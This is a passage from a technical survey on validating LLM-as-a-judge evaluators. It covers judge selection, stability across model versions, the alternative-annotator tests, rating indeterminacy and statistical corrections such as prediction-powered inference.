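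Averages can mislead on both checks. Llama 3.1 8B correctly called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but picked a winner on all 80 pairs that were empty or contained only spaces. The pooled failure rate of 67% misrepresents how the judge handles real answers. In a larger test of 485 questions, Qwen3.5-35B passed both checks with the strict prompt, but on questions with precise instructions it chose the good answer only 38% of the time.

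Usami and colleagues also used pairs of short programs that were written differently but gave the same results on every permitted input, which they confirmed by an exhaustive computer check. Three judges rated all 96 pairs as ties, with both prompts and in both orders. The programs came from eight simple templates, so the result is weak evidence about longer code, but the method extends the test from matching texts to differently worded answers without human labels.

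### Probing the judge with altered instructions

Alterations can also help correct a judge's scores. In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) change the emphasis of the prompt rather than the text. Each *counterfactual probe* tells the judge to give one quality more or less weight than usual, and the change in score shows how strongly the judge responds.

In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol rated a one-line summary of a football article 6 out of 10. The score fell to 5 when the prompt put more weight on coverage of the article's important content, and rose to 7 when it put less. PRISM records the score with more weight minus the normal score (5 − 6 = −1), and the normal score minus the score with less weight (6 − 7 = −1).

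It then uses human ratings to learn how to turn such differences into a correction. With $s^0$ for the normal score, $\Delta_j$ for the differences and $\hat\beta_j$ for the learned weights, the corrected score is

$$\hat y = s^0 - \sum_j \hat\beta_j \Delta_j$$

If the weights for the two differences were 0.3 and 0.2, the corrected score would be 6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 6.5. The weights come from *ridge regression*, which fits the human ratings but penalises large weights so that the correction doesn't follow noise in the training data.

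The researchers tested PRISM on SummEval and on HANNA, a set of short stories with human ratings. One judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was Jev, a model that returns a probability for each score. These are the average Spearman correlations with human ratings, compared with G-Eval on the same models:

| Method | SummEval, Jev | SummEval, Sol | HANNA, Jev | HANNA, Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | 0.654 | 0.693 | 0.459 | 0.462 |
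| PRISM | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.599 | 0.546 |
| G-Eval | 0.701 | 0.721 | 0.528 | 0.587 |

PRISM improved on the uncorrected scores in all four cases, each time by a statistically significant amount. It beat G-Eval with Jev but not with Sol. On four other benchmarks, including MT-Bench and JudgeBench, Jev's gains were at most 1.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

The probes did not need to match the qualities that people had rated. On SummEval, probes about style, such as length, worked about as well for Jev as probes about accuracy and coherence. But the corrections were specific to each judge. For accuracy, Jev's correction went in the opposite direction from Sol's, so a developer who changes the judge should refit the weights.

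PRISM needs human ratings, unlike the corruption and invariance tests. On SummEval, each correction used ratings of about 1,280 summaries. PRISM also needs many extra judgments, and for Sol it used 38 versions of the prompt for each article. Yamamoto and Kuroki have not yet tested whether a correction learned from one group of raters or one task works for another.

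## L2-Bench: choosing a judge model and checking its stability

A developer who has tested several judges still has to pick one and check that its verdicts stay the same over time. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, July 2026) reports a comparison of judges in unusual detail. The benchmark tests how well language models support English teaching, with 1,000 tasks such as planning a 45-minute lesson for teenagers around a given text. A judge checks each response against a list of criteria, such as whether a lesson plan has realistic timings.

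The judge sees only one response at a time, so position bias can't arise. It checks one criterion at a time and answers only "true" or "false". Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults. A response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. If the weights are 10, 8, 6 and −5, a response that meets the first two criteria but has the fault scores (10 + 8 − 5)/24, or 54%.

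### The candidates and the human labels

Edgell and colleagues compared three models using three prompts. One prompt gives the judge an expert reference answer and asks for only a verdict. Another adds worked examples and has the judge write a critique first. The third asks for only a verdict, without a reference.

The gold labels came from education practitioners, who had graded responses criterion by criterion. The comparison used 48 tasks, four for each of 12 teaching skills, with majority verdicts from practitioners on 326 criteria. In a separate rerun test, the judges scored five tasks three times each, with 76 criteria in total. These are the main results:

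| Judge | Prompt | F1 | Kappa | Same verdict in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | reference | 0.942 | 0.746 | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | reference | 0.936 | 0.719 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | no reference | 0.931 | 0.698 | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | reference | 0.925 | 0.681 | 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no reference | 0.920 | 0.664 | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | reference, critique first | 0.899 | 0.594 | 80.3% |
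| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | reference, critique first | 0.889 | 0.561 | 92.1% |

The researchers chose Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, with the reference and no critique. The main text reports a kappa of 0.746 for this judge, but the detailed results list that figure for DeepSeek.

### Why the second-best F1 won

DeepSeek led in agreement by only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, or about three of the 326 criteria. Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge that never changed a verdict in the rerun test. It cost about $0.003 per task, compared with $0.002 for DeepSeek and $0.004 for Sonnet 4.5. Judging all 27,000 responses in the published evaluation would cost about $81 with Sonnet 4.6 and $54 with DeepSeek, so price was a minor consideration.

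Judging can cost more than the work being judged. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as converting the files the judges checked.

The evidence that Sonnet 4.6 is more stable than DeepSeek is weak. DeepSeek changed its verdict on four of the 76 criteria and Sonnet on none, a difference that could easily be chance (p is about 0.12). Sonnet's true rate of changed verdicts could still be nearly 4%. The 76 criteria also come from only five tasks. The rerun test used each model's default temperature, while the final judge runs at temperature 0, where DeepSeek might be steadier. But temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical verdicts, since a judge in *Beyond Leaderboards* changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at that setting.

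The evidence against asking the judge for a critique before its verdict is stronger. Four models, including Kimi K2.5, gave the same verdict in all three runs on an average of 93% of criteria when the prompt didn't ask for a critique, and 84% when it did. Asking for a critique also lowered agreement with people for all three models in the main comparison.

The F1 scores look high partly because practitioners passed most of the criteria, about 77% based on the published accuracy, precision and recall. A judge that passed everything would therefore have an F1 of 0.87, though its kappa would be 0. The same published figures imply that Sonnet 4.6 passed about 22% of the criteria that practitioners had failed, and DeepSeek about 19%. Edgell and colleagues consider passing a poor response the more serious mistake, because it could expose learners to bad material. A developer who agrees should compare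 judges by the share of failures they catch.

The practitioners gave the same verdict 89.8% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.362. They also marked 19% of the criteria as failed when they graded the expert reference answers, so those answers are a useful but imperfect guide for the judge.

### A second judge from another family

Choosing Sonnet 4.6 as the judge risked favouritism, since Claude Opus 4.7, from the same family, ranked first on the benchmark. To check, Edgell and colleagues compared Sonnet's verdicts with DeepSeek's on the 326 criteria. The two judges agreed on 92.3% of them (kappa 0.764), about as closely as either agreed with people.

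This shows that most verdicts don't depend on which of the two models gives them. It is weaker evidence about favouritism, because Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the responses in this sample. To detect favouritism, both judges need to score responses from several model families. Suppose Sonnet gave Opus 86% and GPT 5.4 84%, while DeepSeek gave them 83% and 84%. The judges would then differ by three points on Opus's lead over GPT 5.4, and human labels could show which judge was biased. Opus's published lead is only 1.4 points, so a small bias could change which model comes first.

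Edgell and colleagues leave a fuller test for later work. They argue that a judge's style preferences have less influence when it checks one criterion at a time against a reference. The usual remedy, a judge from an unrelated model family, is difficult for L2-Bench. The benchmark also ranks DeepSeek V3.2, so a DeepSeek judge would be grading a model from its own family too.

### Choosing and confirming on different items

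Reporting a judge's agreement on the items used to choose it tends to exaggerate how good it is. Each candidate's score is partly luck, and the candidate with the highest score has usually had more good luck than the others. Suppose k judges have the same true accuracy μ, their measured scores have a standard error of σ, and the chance errors in those scores have a correlation of ρ because all the judges see the same items. The best score will then average about

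$$\mu + c_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.49 for nine judges. If all nine are truly 90% accurate and ρ is 0.75, the best will score about 91.2% on 326 items and 93.2% on 50. Every rewording of the prompt that a developer tries on the same items adds another candidate.

The remedy is to choose the judge on one set of items and measure its agreement on another. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for BERTScore when they chose its encoder layers using ratings from an earlier contest. Edgell and colleagues don't describe a separate set for confirming their choice. The effect on Sonnet's F1 is probably small, since its F1 wasn't the highest. Its perfect rerun score is more likely to be inflated, because it was the best of 16 results, all from the same five tasks.

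Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, did set items aside, using half of 300 expert-labelled items to select a judge and the other half to confirm the choice. Their benchmark tests whether hidden or misleading instructions can make a model give dangerous medical advice, and the judge rates the harm from 0 to 4. They wanted a judge that returned readable output more than 99% of the time, and they gave priority to catching severe harm because missing it is worse than a false alarm.

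| Judge | Readable output | Severe harm caught, selection half | Severe harm caught, confirmation half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3% | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 75% | 91% |

Mixtral caught the most cases of severe harm in the selection half but didn't meet the requirement for readable output, so Lee and colleagues chose Qwen. The confirmation half supports their decision to reject Llama. It is weaker evidence of how well Qwen catches severe harm, because the percentages are consistent with just 12 severe cases in the selection half and 11 in the confirmation half. On those counts, Qwen caught 9 of 12 and 10 of 11. Lee and colleagues also used consistency between the halves to choose the judge, so the confirmation half wasn't completely independent of the choice.

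The chosen judge's output was readable for all 150 selection items but for only 72.8% of 8,515 later judgments in actual use. Lee and colleagues count unreadable judgments as unsafe, which is cautious but can make the tested models look more dangerous than they are. A prompt with a fuller rubric made all the output readable, but it changed the reported rates of serious harm by 11.5 percentage points on average. Developers should therefore keep tracking failures after choosing a judge, especially if the production texts differ from the selection items.

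The choice of judge had an even larger effect on some harm rates. When a small Qwen model faced direct attacks without any defence, the chosen judge rated 63% of its responses seriously harmful. A 32-billion-parameter judge from the same family rated 1.5% of them seriously harmful, and Mixtral 8x7B rated none. Norman and colleagues found that judge rankings change considerably between benchmarks, so a judge chosen for one benchmark may be a poor choice for another.

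### New versions and repeated calls

Rerunning a judge within one day can't show whether it will give the same scores after its provider updates it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with the human scores were similar, from 0.47 to 0.56, but correlation doesn't reflect constant differences between scores. The judges differed widely in *severity*, meaning how low or high they scored on average. Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it.

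The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, so they are a rough standard. That doesn't affect the 219-point gap between the judge models, because they graded the same essays. On a separate set of English essays, two trained people differed in average score by about 1% of the scale, while the most and least severe judge models differed by 15% to 33%.

All five version changes in the study shifted severity significantly. Average scores fell by 133 points from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. The smallest change was a fall of 19 points, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next would see its students' writing appear to decline sharply even if its quality had not changed. The models ran on a hosted service, so some of the shift could come from changes in the service rather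 than in the models.

Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same and hide the shifts. A drop in agreement can therefore show that something has changed, but not how much to correct the scores.

Averaging repeated calls doesn't solve the problem. The average squared error of a score based on k calls is roughly

$$\text{MSE}(k) = b^2 + d^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

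where b is the judge's average severity, d² is the variance of its other disagreements with the human scores that recur on every call, and σ² is the random variance between calls. More calls reduce only the last term. With three calls, Sonnet 4.6's typical error (the square root of the MSE) was 243 points. If its random variance equals the average for the twelve judges, about 1,880, the error would be about 246 points with one call and 242 with an unlimited number. The repeated scores become more consistent while staying almost as far from the human ones.

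Calibrating against human scores helps more. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average error on a few human-scored essays and subtracted it from the judge's other scores. The typical error, averaged across judges, fell from 191 points to 167 with ten essays and 160 with 100. The remaining error is large because judges also rank the essays differently from people. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

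The study also tested detecting version changes by scoring the same essays with both versions and comparing the results. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift needed about 100. A developer has to keep the old scores to do this, because an old version can become unavailable, as Sonnet 4 did for Sunkavalli partway through the project.

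### A stable judge that used the wrong definition

Hassell and colleagues warned that a stable judge can still apply the wrong standard. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, September 2026) provides an example. Jia and Mu studied whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by inserting an error into the reasoning and having the model continue from there. The model could silently ignore the error (*bypass*), correct it (*self-correction*), or follow it to a wrong answer (*error propagation*). Claude Haiku labelled the cases that a keyword rule couldn't settle.

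The judge's output was stable, but human labellers disagreed with most of the study's self-correction labels. Only 4 of 3,952 calls failed to produce a usable label, and the balance between bypass and self-correction was about the same in the first 500 cases as in the rest. Two people then labelled 500 continuations without seeing the original labels, and agreed with each other on 97.4%. Of the 119 cases that the study had labelled self-correction, they labelled 86 as bypass.

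The prompt was probably responsible. Under its wording, a continuation counted as self-correction if it used the right value, even if it never mentioned the error, while the study's definition required some sign that the error had been noticed. When Jia and Mu tried four versions of the prompt on the continuations that hadn't followed the error, the share labelled bypass ranged from 4% to 89%, a difference that repeating any one version would not have revealed.

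The sample checked by people deliberately included many disputed cases, so it can't give the exact error rate for the whole dataset. But among 60 randomly chosen continuations, people agreed with the study's labels only 77% of the time, about the same as in the full sample. On the cases used to compare prompts, labels based on the stricter definition of self-correction matched people's judgments 84% of the time, compared with 63% for the original definition. The 84% is the best of four results on the same cases, so it needs to be confirmed on new ones.

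The error did not undermine the study's main finding, that models follow inserted errors more often on harder tasks. In 96% of cases, people agreed with the study about whether the inserted error had led to a wrong answer. A developer should check each category separately, because a judge can be reliable on one and not on another.

### Stronger models as the gold standard

Human labels are expensive, so some developers test a cheap judge against other models instead. *CapTrack* (2026) compared candidate judges with one another on 100 responses per benchmark and chose GPT-4o-mini based on the correlations. This can show that a judge scores like the others, but not that its scores are correct, because the judges may share the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges often did.

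Another option is to treat a stronger model's verdicts as gold labels. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) did this in *Omni-MATH*, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad mathematics problems. GPT-4o checked whether each model's answer matched the reference answer, and its verdicts matched human verdicts 98% of the time. The researchers then used about 17,600 of GPT-4o's verdicts to train Omni-Judge, a cheaper open model, and about 2,200 others to test it. Omni-Judge agreed with GPT-4o 91% of the time but with people only 86% of the time.

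Agreement with a gold model sets limits on agreement with people. If the gold model agrees with people at rate g, and the cheap judge agrees with the gold model at rate a on the same yes-or-no items, then

$$a + g - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement with people} \;\le\; 1 - |a - g|$$

With g at 98% and a at 91%, the cheap judge's agreement with people must be between 89% and 93%. The reported 86% is outside this range, so the three figures can't all come from the same items. If g were 80%, the range would be 71% to 89%, too wide to be very useful. The method therefore works best when people have recently checked the gold model on similar texts.

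Even a well-tested judge can become inadequate when the models it judges improve. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) checked and corrected the Omni-MATH problems by hand and compared Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini. Experts reviewed the cases where the two judges disagreed and found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of them, though this is not its overall error rate because it excludes cases where the judges agreed. Ballon and colleagues conclude that Omni-Judge's mistakes were hiding real differences between models well before the problems became too easy.

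For example, suppose one model answers 95% of problems correctly and another 99%, and the judge misgrades 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. The measured scores are 86.0% and 89.2%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. If the better model's answers are also harder for the judge to process, and the judge rejects 14% of the correct ones, that model scores 85.2%, below the weaker model.

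A newer judge doesn't necessarily give better gold labels. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), no judge matched an expert's exact grade on more than 38% of human-written mathematics solutions, and GPT-5.2 matched it on 33.9%. A second human grader matched it on 82%. The judges tended to accept roughly correct arguments where people penalised gaps in the logic, which suggests that grading someone else's solution takes different skills from solving the problem.

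A stronger model can still help examine disputes between judges and people. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. Its grades supported the human grader on 22 and the judges on 18. The regrading identifies proofs that another person should check, but it doesn't show that the human grades were wrong. Many of the disputes arose because people could give a proof 4 or 5 points, while the judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7.

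Judges don't always have to be stronger than the models they compare. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used models from an earlier half-year to compare answers from 16 newer ones. These comparisons predicted the newer models' performance better than scoring each answer separately did, and the choice of judge among the three strongest older models made little difference. An older judge may therefore still be useful for comparing two answers when it can no longer reliably tell whether a single answer is correct.

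## The alternative annotator test: when a judge may replace people

Edgell and colleagues compared judges by F1 and kappa, but neither score is enough to decide whether a judge can replace people. An F1 of 0.8 could be excellent on a task where people often disagree and poor on one where they rarely do. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test, in which a judge may replace human annotators if it represents the rest of the group about as well as one more annotator would.

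### Leaving out one annotator at a time

The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, needs at least three annotators. It sets one aside and scores how well that person's label for each item matches the other annotators' labels, then scores the judge's label against those same labels. For categories, the score is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. For numerical ratings, it is based on the distance from their ratings.

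Suppose annotators A and B pass an answer, C fails it, and the judge passes it. With C set aside, the judge matches both remaining annotators and C matches neither, so the judge does better than C. With A set aside, the judge and A both match B but not C, so they tie.

Let $\bar d_j$ be the share of items on which annotator j does better than the judge, minus the share on which the judge does better. The test allows the judge to be somewhat worse, by a margin ε, because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With n items, and $s_j$ for the standard deviation of the item-by-item results (1, 0 or −1), the test statistic is

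$$t_j = \frac{\bar d_j - \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

If this value is far enough below zero, the judge wins against that annotator. The judge passes the alt-test if it wins against at least half of the annotators. Testing several annotators raises the chance of a false win, so the method applies a stricter significance threshold.

Here is an invented result for 100 pass-or-fail answers and three experts, with a margin of 0.2:

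| Annotator set aside | Annotator better | Judge better | Tie | Difference | p-value | Judge wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 14 | 71 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | yes |
| B | 15 | 10 | 75 | 0.05 | 0.002 | yes |
| C | 15 | 2 | 83 | 0.13 | 0.04 | no |

With only two possible labels, an annotator can beat the judge on an item only when all three people agree and the judge doesn't, so the first column of counts is the same for all three. C's p-value is below 0.05 but above the corrected threshold of 0.027, so the judge doesn't win against C. It wins against the other two and passes.

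Yet each annotator did better than the judge more often than the reverse. Passing means the judge is good enough given its price, and the margin sets what counts as good enough. With a margin of 0.1, this judge would not win against any annotator. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models on real data, the models passed almost everywhere with margins above 0.3 and failed almost everywhere with margins below 0.05.

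### Which judges passed

The researchers tested six models on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, photographs of skin lesions and emotional support for queer teenagers. With no examples in the prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the ten. None passed on SummEval or MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time but won against none of the three experts.

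A judge can also pass the test for one part of a task and fail it for another. Every model that could read images passed when judging the colours of skin lesions, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

In SummEval, people gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency, while most of the models did so only about 30% of the time. Mistral 7B also gave mostly 5s and passed on consistency, although its correlation with human ratings across SummEval was only 0.12. A judge can therefore pass by learning which label is common, which can also produce high raw agreement with a low kappa. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. Putting four rated examples in the prompt also helped, probably by showing the models how people use the scale. In repeated draws of three annotators and 100 SummEval items, the examples raised GPT-4o-mini's average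 share of wins from 0 to 0.77.

A developer could make the test easier by recruiting careless annotators, so the researchers ask users to report how well the annotators agree and to use a smaller margin when agreement is low. They recommend expert annotators where possible. If only one expert is available, the developer can check whether the judge matches that expert better than newly recruited non-experts do. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.

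### AltRA-Test: mixed panels instead of named annotators

The alt-test compares the judge with particular people, so it requires knowing who gave each label and having many labels from each person. Crowdworkers often label only a few items, and many datasets don't identify them. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), by a team that includes all three creators of the alt-test, removes these requirements. It checks whether a panel of people becomes less consistent when the judge takes one of its places.

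The procedure draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each item. It then makes a copy of this panel in which the judge's label replaces one of the three, and computes Krippendorff's alpha for both versions. In the published experiments, the researchers repeated this 300 times. With panels of three, the mixed panel's alpha may fall below the human panel's by at most

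$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - \alpha_{\text{human}})$$

If the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha can be as low as 0.56. If the human alpha is 0.90, the margin is 0.01. The judge passes if the mixed panel's alpha stays within the margin in about 95% or more of the repetitions.

In simulations where the correct labels were known, judges that were more accurate than the simulated people passed 98% of the time with 200 items and 88% of the time with 100. Less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. At any given rate of wrongly passing less accurate judges, AltRA-Test passed more of the good judges than the alt-test did.

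Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Eleven of the datasets did not meet the requirements of earlier tests. Not every model accepts every format, so there were 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Judges passed in 71 of them (35%) when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47%) when they could pass with any of up to five prompting methods.

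The paper's summary that judges pass "in about half of the setups" is based on the second figure, which is optimistic because it counts each judge's best result. The best single method, a majority vote over different prompts, passed in 41% of combinations.

Whether a judge passed the test depended heavily on the dataset. Every judge passed for the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed for hate speech or persuasion. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one person with even the best judge lowered alpha to 0.61. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the test on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed it on 8 of 17, as many as GPT-5.6 Terra.

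One image dataset, CIFAR-10H, has independent correct labels, which allowed a direct check of the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

About 100 items were often enough here too. Among judges that passed with 300 items, the smallest number that would have sufficed averaged 115.

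The test means little when people hardly agree. The margin grows as human agreement falls, and in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha dropped below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their datasets fall below that threshold, including one of preferences between speech clips, which has an alpha of 0.01. A judge can also pass by matching the majority while disagreeing with a smaller group. If the labels identify such groups, a developer can run the test separately for each.

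### Items with more than one defensible rating

Both tests accept the human labels as given, but sometimes one person would accept more than one label for the same item. A comment may be toxic under one reading of the instructions and harmless under another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most studies still force raters to choose one label, which hides whether they would also have accepted another.

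Suppose people think a comment could reasonably be labeled either "toxic" or "not toxic", and pick "not toxic" when they must choose one. Judge A also rates both labels as reasonable but picks "toxic" when forced to choose. Judge B rates only "not toxic" as reasonable. A forced-choice comparison favors B because its label matches the one people picked, even though A agrees with them that both labels are reasonable. A moderator who wants to remove anything arguably toxic would choose B based on this comparison, although A would suit that purpose better.

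Making raters choose a single label loses information that can change the decision about an item. Say that 40% of raters choose "toxic" and 60% choose "not toxic". If β is the share of the second group who would also have accepted "toxic", the share of all raters who accept it is 0.4 + 0.6β. That is 40% if β is 0 and 58% if β is 0.3, so a rule that removes comments most raters would accept as toxic would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can't tell from forced choices alone which case is true, unless the instructions specify what to do when several labels fit.

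The study compared eight models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the comparison allowed for several acceptable labels, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's were.

The human side of this comparison is partly assumed, because the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers instead tried a range of values for β based on how the judges behaved. These values varied widely by judge, from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. The experiments show that relying on forced choices can lead to selecting a bad judge, but not how often this happens in practice.

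The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. Otherwise, raters can mark every label they would accept. For data that already exist, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of answer on 100 items worked almost as well as full sets of acceptable labels. If that is impossible, they suggest comparing the whole distribution of human labels with the judge's instead of using the majority label. This worked nearly as well until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

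### Correcting for known error rates

A judge that shouldn't replace people can still be useful if a developer knows how often it makes each kind of mistake. Suppose it passes 50% of a chatbot's answers. A human-labelled sample shows that it passes 90% of good answers (its *sensitivity*, p) and fails 80% of bad ones (its *specificity*, q). If b is the true share of good answers, the share that the judge passes is

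$$s = bp + (1-b)(1-q)$$

Solving for b gives

$$b = \frac{s+q-1}{p+q-1} = \frac{0.5+0.8-1}{0.9+0.8-1} = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.43$$

Only about 43% of the answers are good. Out of 1,000, about 429 would be good and 571 bad. The judge would pass 386 of the good ones and 114 of the bad ones, 500 in total.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper. It magnifies errors in the two rates because it divides by p + q − 1. The result would be 38% if the specificity were 75% instead of 80%, and 47% if it were 85%. Errors of this size are realistic, since the margin of error for specificity is about eight points with 100 labelled bad answers.

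The rates may also change from one chatbot to another. A new chatbot's mistakes could be harder to spot, and the judge might catch only 60% of its bad answers. If 43% of the chatbot's answers are good, the judge will pass 61% of all answers. Correcting with the old rates lowers that figure only to 59%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of outputs. A developer still needs evidence about the rates for the system under test.

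Raw agreement is no substitute for these rates. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points, so in the worst case it can misorder two models up to 30 points apart.

They also describe a case in which a judge reverses a ranking. Suppose the judge's answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and several stronger models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some others. Each additional correct answer contradicts the judge and counts as a mistake, so the best model comes last. In practice, stronger models miss some questions the judge gets right, but the ranking of the top ten models on MMLU still changed a great deal when Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate there, supplied the answers.

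Labelled data can also make weak judges useful in a panel. Li used half of each benchmark to calibrate how far to trust the combined verdicts. On all four benchmarks, keeping every judge then gave better probability estimates than keeping only the five most accurate. However, the reported errors are surprisingly small. On JudgeBench, they imply that the calibrated panels were right at least 97% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 80% accuracy of the three best judges combined.

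### Prediction-powered estimation

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, corrects a judge's average without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It also works for scores on a scale. People label a random sample of n outputs, and the judge scores those and a much larger number N of others. With $y_i$ for the human score and $f_i$ for the judge's, the estimate of the true average is

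$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (y_i - \lambda f_i)$$

The first term is the judge's average score, and the second corrects the judge's bias. The weight λ sets how much the judge's scores count. When λ is zero, only the human labels count.

Suppose the judge passes 50% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, people pass 42% and the judge passes 49%, so the judge's pass rate is seven points too high. With λ = 1, the estimate is 50 − 7 = 43%. This estimate is close to the 42% from the human labels alone, but it is more precise.

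The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores. With the best λ and many unlabelled outputs, the variance falls by a fraction ρ². For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, ρ² is 0.48, so the margin of error shrinks from about seven points to five, and about 104 labels with the judge give the same precision as 200 without it. A useless judge does no harm if λ is set to its best value, which is then zero, but in practice λ has to be estimated from the labelled sample.

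The August 2026 study *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* turns this gain into a way of ranking metrics. Its authors wanted to know which of two translation systems is better, so they use the difference between the systems' scores on each text. For systems a and b, let $r_{ab}$ be the correlation between the human differences and the metric's differences. The *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio* averages the square over all pairs of K systems:

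$$\text{PPSR} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{a<b} r_{ab}^2$$

A ratio of 0.4 means that a developer who combines the metric with human labels needs about 40% fewer labels for the same precision. On six WMT datasets, the ratio distinguished metrics better and gave more stable rankings than soft pairwise accuracy and other system-level measures.

A metric can score well on this ratio without agreeing with people, because squaring the correlation removes its sign. A metric that consistently prefers the worse translation saves as much annotation as one that prefers the better. That makes sense if human labels will correct the metric, but using it alone would be disastrous. Squaring also keeps chance correlations from cancelling out, so with only 20 labelled texts, unrelated scores would still give a ratio of about 0.05 on average.

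### A limit of half the labels

Judges save the least human labeling when developers test a new model that is better than any available judge, which is also when developers would most like the savings. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge grades answers correctly no more often than the model answers correctly, ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then replace at most half the human labels, however many outputs it scores.

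A strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge no more accurate than the model makes at least as many. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge wrongly fails 50 of those answers and wrongly passes 50 of the 100 incorrect ones. The judge is 90% accurate and its 90% pass rate is exactly right, but half the answers it fails are correct. Here ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, is only about 0.2, so the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by about a fifth. A judge that passed every answer would also be 90% accurate but wouldn't reduce that number at all.

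The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, that the estimate is unbiased, and that the judge is at least 50% accurate. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helps somewhat, but the limit for prediction-powered estimation is still half under a similar condition.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible savings in labels were often much smaller. With yes-or-no verdicts, they exceeded half only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues also cite earlier work on prediction-powered evaluation in which using the judge rarely helped more than having 50% more labels would, equivalent to needing a third fewer.

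The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a developer can train a specialised evaluator that makes fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle save up to three quarters of the labels. Dividing the outputs into groups and sampling from each can also help, but in the researchers' experiments with leading models it rarely raised the savings above half.
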